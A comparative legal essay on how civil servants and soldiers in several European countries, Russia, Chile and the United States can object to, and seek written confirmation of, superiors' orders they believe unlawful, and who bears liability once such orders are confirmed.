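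Under the German act, the official can turn to the next superior, who did not give the order and may find it easier to admit that it was wrong. In Austria, the superior who gave the order decides whether it stands, and section 44 does not require anyone else to review it. But the German act, unlike section 44, does not deem an order withdrawn when a superior fails to answer, so the official has to keep asking while the superior loses nothing by waiting. Referral also helps little when the next superior wanted the order, which is likely if it started as a minister's wish and passed down through several levels.

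Under Article 21a of the EU Staff Regulations, a superior who receives a written objection must reply in writing. If the superior confirms the order but the official thinks the reply does not reasonably address the concern, the official must refer the matter in writing to the next higher authority. If that authority confirms the order in writing, the official must carry it out, unless it is manifestly illegal or breaches safety standards.

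Under this procedure, unlike under Austrian law, the quality of the answer matters. An Austrian superior can end the matter with a single sentence of disagreement. If an EU superior did the same, the official could take the matter to the next level up, so the superior has a reason to address the official's argument.

Article 21a contains no deadline and no rule on whether an official who gets no answer, at either level, must carry out the order. By contrast, under Article 10a of the Staff Regulations, in the text on EUR-Lex, each institution sets a period of at least fifteen working days for its staff committees to deliver their opinions, and if no opinion arrives in time, the institution decides without it.

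### Orders that cannot wait

These procedures take time, so section 44 has an exception for cases where delay would be dangerous. For example, if a river is rising, a superior may order an official to have water pumped onto private land without the usual notice to the owner. The official may doubt that this is lawful but has to act. The exception should not apply when a minister is in a hurry to have an application rejected before a press conference, because delay would not put anyone in danger.

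The Austrian exception depends on the facts, not on the superior's opinion of them, which is why the VwGH left the question of urgency open in the colonel's case. This makes it harder for superiors to avoid objections by calling everything urgent. But officials have to judge the urgency themselves, often within minutes, and may face disciplinary proceedings if they get it wrong.

Under EU law, if the immediate superior considers that an order must be carried out promptly, the official has to comply unless it is manifestly illegal or unsafe, but can demand the order in writing. This rule is easier to apply in a crisis but easier to abuse. German officials must act at once if their superior demands it because delay would be dangerous and the next superior cannot decide in time. They can ask for written confirmation immediately afterwards.

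Section 44 requires no written record after an urgent order, although there is usually time to make one by then. The Austrian rule for senior prosecution offices is better on this point because it allows the written record to come later but still requires it. An official who has pumped water onto somebody's land may need proof of the order more than a clerk who has rejected an application does.

Article 17 in Taiwan and Article 9 in Ukraine contain no exception for urgent cases. This may cause little difficulty when the superior is easy to reach, since someone who can telephone an order can often write a short message as well. Confirmation is harder to get if the superior is at the scene of an accident or if it needs a signature to be valid.

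The table compares the rules. The Ukrainian entry refers to the version of July 2017.

| | Who must answer | By when | In what form | What silence means | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, federal officials | The superior who gave the order | No deadline | In writing, no set wording | The order counts as withdrawn | The official acts without waiting |
| Austria, orders within a prosecution office | The superior | No deadline | In writing | The order counts as withdrawn | The prosecutor may have to act first and cannot insist on release from the case |
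| Taiwan | The superior | No deadline | In writing with a signature | Unclear; only a refusal counts as withdrawal | No exception in Article 17 |
| Ukraine | The superior | Within one day | In writing | The order counts as cancelled | No exception in Article 9 |
| Germany, federal officials | The immediate superior, then the next one up | No deadline | In writing if the official asks | No stated consequence | The official acts at once if the next superior cannot decide in time |
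| EU | The immediate superior, then the next level up | No deadline | In writing if the objection was in writing; always in writing at the next level | No stated consequence | The official acts at once if the superior considers it necessary |

### Who should bear the cost of silence

The main argument for deemed withdrawal is that it makes silence useless to a superior who knows that an order is improper. If the official had to obey an unanswered order, such a superior would do best to ignore the objection, because the order would be carried out and the files would not show that the superior had insisted on it. Under the Austrian and Ukrainian rules, the superior must confirm the order in writing to have it carried out, which creates a record. A superior who believes in the order can do this with a short e-mail.

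The rule also has a drawback, because an order lapses whether the superior avoids answering or never saw the message. Suppose a supervisor tells the clerk to pay an applicant immediately, and the clerk mistakenly believes that the law requires another certificate first. The clerk objects by e-mail on the supervisor's last day before a holiday, and the supervisor does not see the message. The order lapses although it was lawful, and the applicant has to wait for the money. Such cases will sometimes happen, because the rule applies even when the objection is mistaken.

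In Austria, an accidental lapse should mostly just cause delay, since the supervisor can repeat the order after the holiday and urgent payments do not have to wait. The Ukrainian deadline makes such lapses more likely. Taiwan avoids most of them because an order lapses there only if the superior refuses the request, which requires having received it. But this rule also protects superiors who pretend not to have received the request.

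Deemed withdrawal makes most sense when a wrongful act would be harder to undo than a delay. For example, an asylum seeker turned back at a border may be impossible to find again, whereas a late payment can be made up with interest. The urgency exception should apply when waiting is the greater danger.

A less obvious weakness is that an order can lapse without anyone else knowing. The supervisor who wanted the application rejected without a hearing can let the order to the first clerk lapse and give the same order orally to a colleague less likely to object. Section 44 does not prevent this, and the supervisor's own manager need not learn that anyone had doubts. The Ukrainian duty to report upwards does not help, because it applies only when the superior has confirmed the order. German and EU officials take their doubts to the next level, but have no deadline to rely on if nobody answers.

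The two approaches would work better together. An order could lapse if the superior has not confirmed it within, say, three working days, which would give a deputy time to deal with the mail of a superior who is away. The official could then send the objection to the next level with a note that the order has lapsed. The next level could reissue the order if it was lawful and someone had missed the message, or could ask the superior why a colleague received the same order a week later.

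## Who answers for a confirmed order

In most systems, once a superior has confirmed a contested order in writing, the official must carry it out even if it is unlawful. Most codes compensate for this by shifting responsibility to the superior, though some shift more than others. Russian law instead requires the official to refuse an unlawful order even after it has been confirmed.

### Discipline, damages and criminal law

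An official who acts unlawfully can face discipline from their employer, a compensation claim from anyone who suffered damage, and a criminal conviction. Protection against one does not always extend to the others.

German law treats officials' disciplinary and financial liability separately. Under section 77 of the Federal Civil Servants Act, in the 2024 text on oeffentlicher-dienst.info, officials commit a disciplinary offence if they culpably breach their duties, and carelessness is enough. Section 75 requires them to compensate their employer only for damage they caused intentionally or through gross negligence. An injured citizen normally claims against the state, which can then try to recover the money from the official. A clerk who carelessly approves a faulty application may therefore receive a reprimand but owe no compensation.

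*Aspekte zu Dienstpflichten von Beamten* (2021), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that German officials must check that every official act is lawful before performing it, even when a superior has ordered it. How closely they must check depends on their responsibilities, training and experience, so a lawyer who heads a division has to notice more than a new clerk. Failing to check can itself be a disciplinary offence. An official who carries out an unlawful order without objecting therefore risks discipline, and the confirmation procedure offers a way to avoid that risk.

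### Where the responsibility goes

Section 63 of the German act frees officials of personal responsibility for a contested order, and obliges them to carry it out, only once the next superior has confirmed it. Oral confirmation has the same effect, but an official who does not ask for it in writing may struggle to prove it later. An official who still doubts the order but carries it out after the immediate superior's first answer has not completed the procedure and remains responsible. In an emergency, the immediate superior can release the official from responsibility by demanding that the order be carried out at once.

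Section 63 does not list the kinds of liability it covers. But disciplinary penalties and claims by the employer both require a breach of duty, and an official who complies with the section has not committed one.

Chile's Administrative Statute is more explicit about who becomes responsible. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *DFL 29, Hacienda* (2004), in the version in force in March 2025, requires officials who consider an order illegal to object in writing. If the superior repeats the order in writing, the official must comply and is exempt from responsibility, which falls entirely on the superior. Both must send copies of their messages to the next higher authority within five days of the last message. Article 64 obliges managers to monitor the legality of their staff's actions at all times, so the authority that receives the copies should not simply file them. But the official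 does not have to wait for its response.

In Turkey the protection is in Article 137 of the constitution, which applies to everyone in public service, whatever their position. An employee who finds that an order conflicts with a regulation, a presidential decree, a statute or the constitution must not carry it out and must tell the superior who gave it. If the superior insists and repeats the order in writing, the employee carries it out and bears no responsibility. Parliament cannot remove this protection by ordinary statute, but the article allows statutory exceptions for military duties and for urgent measures to protect public order or security.

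Portugal protects officials who have asked for confirmation, even if they never receive it. Under Article 177 of the 2014 law on public employment, officials cannot be disciplined for carrying out a legitimate superior's order on a service matter if they first complained about it or demanded that it be put in writing. Officials who think the order illegal must say so when they make the complaint or demand. If no answer comes in the time the order can safely wait, the official reports the exact order and the unanswered request in writing to the immediate superior, and then carries out the order. Silence has the opposite effect in Austria. In Portugal, the superior gets the order carried out without having signed anything. Article 271 of the constitution excludes liability in similar terms but does not limit this to disciplinary liability.

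Article 17 of Italy's 1957 decree on state employees requires an employee who considers an order plainly unlawful to protest to the superior and give reasons. If the superior renews the order in writing, the employee must carry it out. Article 18 covers liability. Employees who acted on an order they were bound to follow do not have to compensate the state, but the superior remains liable.

Austria's section 44 contains no clause releasing officials from responsibility. But an official who follows a confirmed order fulfils a duty, so there should be no ground for discipline. A separate statute on official liability prevents the state from recovering compensation from an official who acted on a superior's order, unless the superior plainly lacked authority or the official broke criminal law.

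### Orders that a signature cannot save

Turkey, Portugal and Italy, like Austria, make an exception for crimes. Under the Turkish constitution, a person who carries out a criminal order cannot escape responsibility. In Portugal, the duty to obey ends whenever compliance would involve any crime. Italy's Article 17 forbids the employee to perform an act that criminal law prohibits.

The German exception is wider in that it also covers administrative offences, which are minor breaches punishable by a fine. A driver does not have to obey a confirmed order to drive an office car with bald tyres, for example. The exception is narrower in that it applies only if the official could recognise that the act was punishable. An official who objects for a different reason, and could not have known that the act broke an obscure penal provision, must still comply and is released from responsibility.

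This condition does not apply to human dignity. An order to make a detainee undress in front of other detainees does not bind a German official even after two superiors have confirmed it, and the official cannot plead ignorance of a penal provision. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages list further conditions for the duty to obey. The superior must be competent to give the order, and the official must be competent to carry it out. The order must also serve official purposes, which a confirmed order to repair the superior's private roof would not do.

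"All responsibility" in Chile's Article 62 probably does not include criminal liability, though the article makes no exception for crimes and the phrase could be read that broadly. Article 61 requires the same officials to report crimes they discover at work to prosecutors, the police or a criminal court. That duty is hard to reconcile with a duty to commit a crime when a superior insists in writing.

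Countries disagree most about manifestly unlawful orders, whose illegality would be plain to any reasonable person in the official's place. Under the EU Staff Regulations, such an order does not bind the official even after the higher authority has confirmed it. French officials must not follow an order that is manifestly unlawful and likely to cause serious harm to a public interest. In Italy, plain unlawfulness entitles the employee to protest, but the employee must still comply if the superior renews the order in writing, unless the order is criminal. German law also has no separate exception for manifestly unlawful orders.

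### Arbitrary orders in Austria

Austrian judges have added an exception. An order that a superior gives arbitrarily has no legal effect, so officials need not follow it even if the superior confirms it in writing.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof judges arbitrariness by the authority's behaviour as a whole. Signs include repeatedly misjudging the law, failing to investigate a decisive point and ignoring the facts of the case. An application of the law that no reasonable argument could support can also be a sign, as can a decision based purely on the official as a person, such as a transfer meant to punish someone the superior dislikes. The exception therefore covers some manifestly unlawful orders, but not an ordinary legal mistake, even a clear one.

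The judges use a "rough" check to decide whether an order binds the official at all, and a "fine" check to decide whether a binding order nevertheless violated the official's rights. The rough check covers the superior's authority, criminal law, arbitrariness and, if the official objected, whether the superior repeated the order in writing. If an order passes the rough check but fails the fine one, the official had to follow it even though it was unlawful.

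The distinction between a void order and a merely unlawful one matters when an official has already disobeyed. Suppose an authority orders an official to work at another office, the official stays away, and the authority withholds pay. According to VwGH (2018), the official can argue in the pay proceedings that the order was arbitrary and therefore void, but mere unlawfulness is irrelevant there. Someone who ignores a confirmed order will therefore lose the pay unless a court finds a grave defect in the order.

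### The project leader at the patent office

Officials can ask their authority for a formal ruling on whether an order binds them, rather than risk guessing wrong. They can appeal the ruling, as a project leader at the Austrian patent office did in 2014.

The official led a project to analyse the office's work processes. His immediate superior repeatedly told him to send his project reports straight to the president of the office. The official thought this violated section 54 of the Civil Servants' Service Act, which requires officials to submit requests about their duties to their immediate superior, who must then forward them. He objected on 13 May 2014 and immediately received the order again in writing.

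On 16 June he applied for rulings on whether he had been obliged to follow the order and whether the refusal to forward his reports broke section 54. The patent office rejected both applications on 1 September without deciding either question. It argued that the order concerned only his project work and did not affect his personal rights, and that disciplinary proceedings could settle the matter if necessary. It also saw no legal danger for him, because a written repetition of the order would justify him in following it even if it was unlawful.

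In BVwG (2016), Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the office should have answered the first question. An official can ask whether following an order is among his duties and need not wait for disciplinary proceedings to find out. Otherwise he could test a doubtful order only by disobeying it and risking punishment. Germany has a partial counterpart. Officials there have the right to request disciplinary proceedings against themselves to clear up a suspicion, but only if a suspicion already exists.

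The court then decided the question itself, against the project leader. Nobody claimed that the order was criminal. His superior had authority to decide whether the work belonged to the project or to his own unit, and the usual reporting line did not have to apply in a project. The project leader had complained of bullying and submitted extracts from a diary about it, but the court found no sign of arbitrariness and considered direct reporting sensible. His objection had not cancelled the order either, because the order was immediately repeated in writing.

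His second application failed because officials can obtain a ruling on whether a binding order is lawful only if it affects their own legal position, and the project leader had no personal right to send reports through his immediate superior. The BVwG noted that the objection procedure has no such requirement. The benefits clerk can therefore object to skipping the hearing, but once the supervisor has confirmed the order, the clerk cannot get a ruling on whether the applicant should have had a hearing.

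The ruling also came twenty months after the objection. A procedure this slow can settle disputes about instructions that recur, such as where to send reports, but it will rarely help with an order that the official has to carry out this week.

### Refusal after confirmation in Russia

Russia once had a rule much like those of its neighbours. In *Проблемы исполнения неправомерных поручений руководителей государственными служащими в современной России*, Vinokurov (2022), a law professor at a fire service university in St Petersburg, traces how it changed. Under a law in force from 1995 to 2004, officials who doubted an order had to report this in writing to their immediate superior, the person who issued the order and a higher superior. If the higher superior confirmed the order in writing, the officials had to carry it out unless doing so was a criminal or administrative offence. The superior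 who confirmed the order was liable for it. If no higher superior was available, the person who issued the order could confirm it.

Article 15 of the Civil Service Law of 2004 reversed the effect of confirmation. A civil servant may not carry out an unlawful order and must explain in writing why it is unlawful, naming the provisions it would violate. If the superior then confirms the order in writing, the civil servant must still refuse to carry it out. If the civil servant complies, both are liable.

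The duty to refuse is meant to stop officials from using a superior's signature as an excuse, but it gives the superior little reason to sign. A Turkish superior who confirms an order gets it carried out, whereas a Russian superior who does so obliges the official to refuse and leaves written evidence of the unlawful order. A Russian superior who wants the order carried out will do better to ignore the objection and pressure the official in person. Article 15 does not specify what happens to an order that the superior fails to confirm. Vinokurov thinks it should count as never given.

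Russian scholars have also criticised what the article demands of subordinates. Demin points out that they have to teach their superior how to interpret the law, which he considers unrealistic in a normal state apparatus. Sigarev describes an official who must analyse the order at short notice, draft an objection, find the courage to hand it over and then refuse. Complying may lead to penalties, and refusing may lead to conflict with the person who controls the official's career. These are judgements, not counts of cases, but the difference from the Austrian procedure is real, because there the official has to speak up once and can then obey.

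Article 15 covers only part of the Russian state service. Other services have their own rules, some of them stricter. Police officers, for example, cannot justify their conduct by citing a superior's unlawful order. Vinokurov proposes a single rule that would restore the duty to obey after written confirmation and make the superior liable. During emergencies, orders to save lives or property would need no confirmation, and the superior might escape liability depending on the circumstances. His draft excludes unlawful orders in general but, unlike the 1995 law, has no express exception for confirmed orders to commit an offence. This would be a serious gap.

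### One permit in four countries

Suppose an official in a licensing office receives an order to approve a restaurant permit. The law requires a fire inspection of the kitchen first, and nobody has done one. The supervisor honestly but mistakenly believes that an inspection of the previous tenant's kitchen is enough. The official objects in writing, citing the inspection rule, and the supervisor confirms the order in writing. A month after the restaurant opens, a fire in the kitchen damages the flat above. Assume that the national rules described above apply to this office and that issuing the permit was unlawful but not an offence.

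In Austria, the official has to issue the permit once the confirmation arrives. The state may have to compensate the owner of the flat, but it cannot recover the money from the official. The official could ask for a ruling on whether the order was binding and would probably learn that it was, since the supervisor's reading of the law was mistaken but not absurd. The result could change if the official knew for certain that the permit was illegal, because Austrian criminal law punishes officials who knowingly abuse their powers intending to harm someone's rights. An order that required this would be criminal, and the official could refuse it.

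A German official whose supervisor confirms a contested order must also take the objection to the next superior. If that superior upholds the order too, the official issues the permit and is free of responsibility for it. An official who issues the permit without taking this step keeps full responsibility. If the employer then alleges gross negligence and demands compensation, the written objection may count against the official, because it shows that the official had recognised the problem and makes it harder to claim a simple oversight.

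In Chile, the supervisor only has to repeat the order in writing. The official then issues the permit, and the supervisor alone answers for it. Within five days, both send the correspondence to the higher authority, which might notice the missing inspection and intervene before the restaurant opens. If the supervisor had repeated the order only by telephone, the official would not have been exempt from responsibility.

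The Russian official must refuse. If the official issues the permit anyway, the supervisor's signature helps prove the supervisor's part in it but does not protect the official. An official who refuses has followed Article 15 but still has to work for the supervisor the next day. In this example, only the Russian rule would have kept the restaurant closed until somebody inspected the kitchen, provided the official had the courage to follow it.

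Suppose instead that the restaurant owner has bribed the supervisor, and the official knows this. If issuing the permit would make the official a party to the crime, the confirmation has no effect in Austria or Germany. In Chile, the official has to report the bribe to the authorities.

### Whether a signature makes unlawful orders easier

A drawback of transferring liability is that officials no longer have the fear of a reprimand or a claim for damages as a reason to resist an unlawful order. A determined superior who is willing to sign can then count on subordinates to carry out the order even if they disagree with it. In the permit example, the Chilean official has less reason to keep arguing once the supervisor has answered.

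Lawyers can reply that confirmation moves the official's liability to the superior who made the decision. The superior had a choice, but the official had a legal duty to comply once the order was confirmed, and it would be unfair to punish the official for fulfilling that duty. Confirmation does not make the order lawful, so the missing inspection remains a defect of the permit. Officials also remain liable for carrying out the most serious orders, because a superior's signature does not protect them if they could recognise the ordered act as a crime.

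This reply is convincing as far as the official is concerned. But written confirmation prevents unlawful orders only if somebody holds the superior to account. Vinokurov complains that Russian managers who give unlawful orders face no consequences, and thinks fewer would give them if they expected serious ones. The same problem arises wherever the signed confirmation stays in the superior's office. The Chilean rule deals with this better than the Austrian one because it sends the confirmation to someone with the authority and duty to act on it.

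A general duty to refuse would avoid the side effect, but it would also let any official who was convinced of a legal point block a superior, even if the official was wrong about the law. Read literally, Article 15 would require even the mistaken official to refuse, since the duty depends on what the official believes to be unlawful. A compromise would be to keep the transfer of liability for ordinary legal mistakes and to end the duty to obey when an order is manifestly unlawful, as EU law does. Officials would then have to recognise only the clear cases themselves. Italy's rule is the hardest to defend on this view, because it lets a superior settle exactly the plainly unlawful cases with a second signature.

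## Written orders and log entries in armed forces

Armies are reluctant to make obedience depend on written confirmation because a soldier who objects to an order may have only minutes to wait for an answer, while an official can usually wait a day or a week. Austrian soldiers can ask for a contested order in writing, but those who are not career soldiers must obey even if the written version never comes. American service members have no general right to a written order and depend much more on their own notes.

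### The Austrian soldier's written order

Austria's General Service Regulations for the army (Allgemeine Dienstvorschriften, ADV) have applied since 1 March 1979. Under section 6(5), reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 6 ADV Befehlsgebung*, a soldier who receives an oral order can demand it in writing before carrying it out if it concerns militarily important facts, messages or plans, or if the superior has rejected the soldier's objection to it. The superior must then provide the written order unless the needs of the service prevent it. The written order must give the place and time and bear the superior's signature, but its content can be in keywords.

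Suppose a sergeant tells a conscript to drive a loaded lorry across a wet meadow to save twenty minutes. The driver thinks the lorry will get stuck and suggests the road. If the sergeant insists, the driver can ask for the order in writing. A note on the back of a map saying "lorry 3 across meadow", with the place, the time and a signature, would be enough. It would prove that the sergeant chose the route but not that the driver had warned him, because the regulations do not require the written order to mention the objection.

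The next section, in JUSLINE's *§ 7 ADV Gehorsam*, lets soldiers object only if they believe that the order comes from someone without authority, that it would require a crime, that obstacles they cannot remove prevent them from carrying it out, or that the interest of the service urgently requires a change. The driver could use the last ground, since a lorry stuck in a meadow cannot be used.

The list does not include ordinary unlawfulness. Suppose the rules for exercises also require the landowner's consent, and nobody has asked the farmer. A civil servant could object to such an order under section 44 of the Civil Servants' Service Act, but the conscript could not object on this ground alone. He could ask whether the farmer has agreed, because soldiers must ask when they have doubts about an order, but asking does not count as an objection and does not entitle him to a written version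 of the order.

The army rule is almost the reverse of the civil service rule. Section 44 covers only legal concerns, while the army regulations admit practical concerns, and legal ones only if they would justify refusing the order. This makes some sense, since a lorry driver, for example, knows more about wet ground than about land law. But it leaves conscripts with no formal way to object to an order that is unlawful but does not justify refusal.

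If a soldier's objection fails, the soldier must still refuse an order that would require a crime or comes from someone without authority, even if it is signed, and must immediately report the intention to disobey. If the objection was practical, the soldier must carry out the order without delay. That duty is hard to reconcile with the right to demand a written version before acting, unless the writing takes almost no time, which is presumably why keywords are enough.

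The regulations contain no counterpart to deemed withdrawal. A sergeant who refuses without good reason to write the order down breaches his own duty, but the order stands, and a driver who keeps waiting for the note risks punishment for disobedience. The driver can complain later, but the decision may come long after he has carried out the order. According to Götz (2001), in *Das österreichische und das deutsche Wehrrecht*, a doctoral thesis on Austrian and German military law, soldiers could file an ordinary complaint until the seventh day after learning of the problem, and the superior responsible had six weeks to decide it.

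According to Götz, the written version lets soldiers document their point of view and can serve as evidence in disciplinary or complaint proceedings. The second use is more realistic, because a note in keywords will rarely record the soldier's view unless the soldier persuades the superior to add a few words about the objection. Written confirmation therefore serves mainly as proof in the army, whereas Austria's highest administrative court refused to treat it as merely a means of proof in the civil service.

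Proof matters especially on operations. At the time of the thesis, the commander of a soldier's unit decided all disciplinary cases during a deployment and could impose up to 21 days of detention. The officer who had given the contested order could therefore also judge the soldier for disobeying it. A special appeal body reviewed the harsher penalties, and a signed note would have given it evidence besides the commander's account.

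### Two rules in one battalion

Austrian career soldiers have better protection than conscripts. Götz explains that the army regulations apply to soldiers in an employment relationship only where the law on public employment does not provide otherwise. Section 44 of that law does provide otherwise, so career soldiers with civil servant status can object to a merely unlawful order, and the order lapses if the superior does not repeat it in writing.

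On 11 November 2021, an infantry battalion, Jägerbataillon 24, issued an order on containing Covid. Among other things, it required staff to follow the "3G" rule at work by showing that they had been vaccinated, had recovered or had tested negative. Five days later, a soldier with civil servant status objected in writing because he suspected that the order violated criminal law and the constitution. His superior repeated the order in writing.

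On 24 November the soldier asked for a formal ruling on whether he had to comply. The army's command ruled on 20 December that he did, and he appealed to the Federal Administrative Court. The court ruled against him in JUSLINE's *TE Bvwg Erkenntnis 2022/5/19 W111 2251212-1* (2022). The order had not lapsed, because his superior had repeated it in writing. It came from a competent authority and did not require him to commit a crime, so he had a duty to follow it.

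The judge also rejected the constitutional argument, on the ground that the workplace rule rested on indisputable medical findings. This finding did not affect the duty to obey, because even an unconstitutional order generally binds a civil servant once the superior has confirmed it.

He may have overlooked a better objection, that the order cited an expired regulation. The battalion's order named a Covid regulation that ceased to apply on 15 November, the day before he objected, and his request for a ruling still referred to it. The judge found that a later regulation contained the same workplace rule and covered the whole army, so the change did not help him. But the objection would at least have been legally conceivable, and the superior could have answered it by correcting the reference.

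The judgment describes the objection procedure as a way to clarify, explain, modify or withdraw an order. The order's final content is therefore unknown until the procedure ends, so officials must complete it before they ask for a formal ruling on the order. The patent office project leader discussed earlier had followed this sequence.

The workplace rule also applied to conscripts. A conscript in the same battalion could have objected that the order required a crime, but not solely because he doubted that it was constitutional. He also could not have demanded a written repetition, since section 6(5) covers only oral orders. If the superior had ignored both men, the order would have lapsed for the career soldier but remained in force for the conscript.

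Military necessity cannot explain this difference, because both men served in the same barracks under the same commander. Section 44 already has an exception for urgent cases, which would cover most situations in which an army cannot wait. Austria could extend the civil service procedure to conscripts without much risk to discipline, at least for peacetime matters such as workplace health rules.

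### Protection without an objection in Germany

Unlike Austrian soldiers, German soldiers have no formal right to object to an order, and Götz lists no German right to a written version of it. A German soldier can ask the superior to reconsider, report the matter, file a complaint or write to the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces. Meanwhile, the order is generally binding, even if it is unlawful. The exceptions include orders that require a crime, violate human dignity, break the general rules of international law or serve no official purpose.

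A German soldier still has to follow an order that involves only an administrative offence. The official from the previous section could refuse to drive an office car with bald tyres, but a soldier generally could not refuse the same order on that ground.

Götz argues that in return, the law in both countries spares soldiers difficult legal analysis and relieves them of responsibility for carrying out a merely unlawful order, since they can normally trust their superiors to respect the law. Soldiers do not have to object first, whereas a German civil servant receives the same protection only after taking the objection to two superiors.

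A soldier who obeys a merely unlawful order is already protected, so a signed order adds less protection than it does in the civil service. This explains much of the difference between military and civil service practice.

The drawback is that soldiers have less reason than officials to speak up, because a soldier who notices a legal fault and stays silent is usually safe. Both armies try to counter this by expecting soldiers to think about their orders. Under the Austrian regulations, a soldier who follows an order literally, without regard to its obvious purpose, has not fulfilled the duty to obey. But thinking about an order's purpose is different from checking whether it is lawful, and the protection in both countries is based on the idea that soldiers should not have to do much legal checking.

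### No general right in the United States

James Baker, a former chief judge of the top US military appeals court, sets out the American position in *Obedience to Orders, Lawful Orders, and the Military's Constitutional Compact* (Just Security, 2020). Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the form of an order and the way it reaches the subordinate don't matter as long as the order is understandable. Military judges ask whether a reasonable person would have understood that they were being ordered to perform a military duty. A soldier who answers "put it in writing" and then waits may therefore already be disobeying.

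The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a collection of legal texts for lawyers, reproduces the offences of disobeying orders. A court-martial can punish anyone who wilfully disobeys a lawful command of a superior commissioned officer, and in wartime the punishment can be death. Courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey it at their own risk. This inference does not extend to patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit a crime.

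The Orders Project, which publishes the sourcebook, began in 2020 and puts service members in touch with lawyers. Its page *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* (2025), issued on 3 December, advises service members to get a clear order, preferably in writing. They can repeat the order back or request written clarification, and they should make sure they know who it comes from. But they should not delay compliance while they seek clarification, and should assume they have to comply immediately unless told otherwise.

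In this advice, a written order is useful, but obedience never depends on having one. The Austrian conscript is in a similar position once his practical objection has failed, except that his sergeant has a duty to write the order down, while an American sergeant can decline.

Service members have a duty to disobey an order that is manifestly unlawful and requires a clearly criminal act, or that they actually know violates the law. When an order's legality is less clear, The Orders Project recommends seeking advice immediately if circumstances permit, for example from the chain of command, a military defence lawyer or a chaplain. It warns against stating a refusal unless the order is clearly illegal. Service members who are compelled to comply should do only what the order requires.

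This last recommendation is narrower than the Austrian duty to follow an order's purpose and not just its wording. It is sensible for a soldier who may later have to explain each step to an investigator, because improvising to make a doubtful order succeed may make the soldier responsible for things nobody ordered.

Baker would rather place the burden of assessing an order's legality on the people who give it, through legal review before it goes out, than on every private in the US military. In 2020 the armed forces had about 4,600 uniformed lawyers for this and other work. If an order may be controversial or novel, he wants only the most senior commanders to issue it, in writing and with a documented legal review. The written order would then exist before anybody objected, which suits an organisation in which objecting is risky. The proposal would not help a soldier whose commander ignored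 the procedure.

The proposal has a precedent at the top of the US government. The staff of the National Security Council, which works for the president, tends to pass "guidance" to the Defense Department. This guidance is a military order if it comes from the president and directs a military duty, but only a suggestion if it comes from the staff alone. Officials have therefore written memos for some years to record the president's specific directions, as Baker describes in Just Security. The memos show whether the person with authority made the decision, which a junior soldier may also need to know when a clerk relays a message.

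The table shows what happens when a soldier objects to an oral order but the superior insists on it. It leaves out orders that would require committing a crime.

| | Right to a written version | Duty to act | If no written version comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian career soldier with a legal concern | Yes | Can wait for it unless delay would be dangerous | The order lapses |
| Austrian conscript with a practical concern | Yes, unless the needs of the service prevent it | Must act without delay | The order stands |
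| German soldier | No specific right | Must generally obey | The order stands |
| US service member | No general right | Should assume that immediate compliance is required | The order stands |

### The American dispute over unlawful orders

The Orders Project published its advice during a political dispute. On 18 November 2025, six members of Congress released a video urging military and intelligence personnel to disobey illegal orders. *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) recounts that President Trump accused the six members of treason and called for their arrest. He later suggested their execution, and his press secretary then said he had not meant it.

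Ten days after the video, CNN and the Washington Post reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered the military to "kill them all" during the first of a series of strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs. When Maurer, a former army lawyer, wrote about the report in January 2026, it was not publicly known whether the admiral directing the mission had understood this as authority to fire a second missile at two survivors. A written order would have settled whether Hegseth gave the order and how he worded it, though people might still have disputed its meaning.

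An order to fire on shipwrecked people would not have been binding even if it had been signed. The Defense Department's law of war manual, which The Orders Project reprints, gives this as an example of a clearly illegal order. Members of the armed forces must refuse such orders.

The legality of the strikes themselves is harder for a subordinate to judge. Most expert commentators considered them illegal, according to Maurer, and the United States carried out at least 35 in 2025. A drone operator ordered to fire on one of these boats would receive the order through the chain of command. The order would relate to a military mission and would not violate the operator's own rights, so nothing in the manual's explanation of orders from a superior officer would mark it as unlawful. Lawyers would have to determine whether it exceeds the president's constitutional powers or breaks a treaty. The operator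 could request the order in writing and receive it within minutes without learning anything about its legality.

Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, said in the video that the law on refusing illegal orders was clear. Maurer disagrees, because US military law contains no exact definition of an unlawful order. It punishes disobedience to lawful orders but has no offence of obeying unlawful ones. Eugene Fidell, who co-edited the Orders Project's sourcebook, argued in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as it could be and that soldiers with serious doubts should seek legal advice unless they had to act immediately.

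Maurer proposes a statutory definition of an unlawful order that would cover both oral and written orders. An order would be unlawful if, among other things, it required a crime or a breach of a treaty, exceeded the superior's authority or conflicted with the constitution. Superiors who knowingly or recklessly gave such an order would commit an offence, and so would subordinates who failed to disobey it. He also wants the law to encourage or require subordinates who doubt an order's legality to ask a superior about it, and to give military lawyers a stronger role in reviewing such orders.

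These changes would give written confirmation more force. If a captain told a colonel in writing that an order broke a treaty, and the colonel signed a confirmation without consulting a lawyer, the exchange would be strong evidence that the colonel was reckless. The colonel would therefore have good reason to get legal advice first.

But the proposals could also trap subordinates, because a captain would commit an offence by disobeying an order that turned out to be lawful and might commit one by obeying an order that turned out to be unlawful. A duty to ask would help only if the captain could wait for the answer. Congress could solve this by suspending the duty to obey until a lawyer had replied, unless the order was urgent. Maurer would keep the defence of obedience, which reduces the problem, but the captain could raise it only after a prosecution had begun.

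Many soldiers will not ask for written confirmation anyway. Maurer suspects that they are least likely to question an order when the superior far outranks them, when the task is routine and when they trust the superior's judgement. He bases this on experience and intuition, and notes that nobody has studied what leads service members to believe that an order is lawful. If he is right, a procedure that relies on the subordinate to object is least likely to catch bad orders from the top, where a mistake can do the most damage.

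### Orders given in a hurry

Urgency is the best argument against written orders in armed forces. Baker writes that one would expect the order to begin the D-Day landings to be in writing, but nobody would expect a platoon leader to give instructions "in writing and in triplicate" during a firefight.

The Austrian army's exception covers more than emergencies. Section 44 requires a danger that means the measure cannot be postponed, while section 6(5) refers only to the needs of the service. Enemy fire would count, and presumably so would a convoy about to leave. The regulations do not specify who decides whether the exception applies. In practice the superior will decide, since the soldier has to obey either way.

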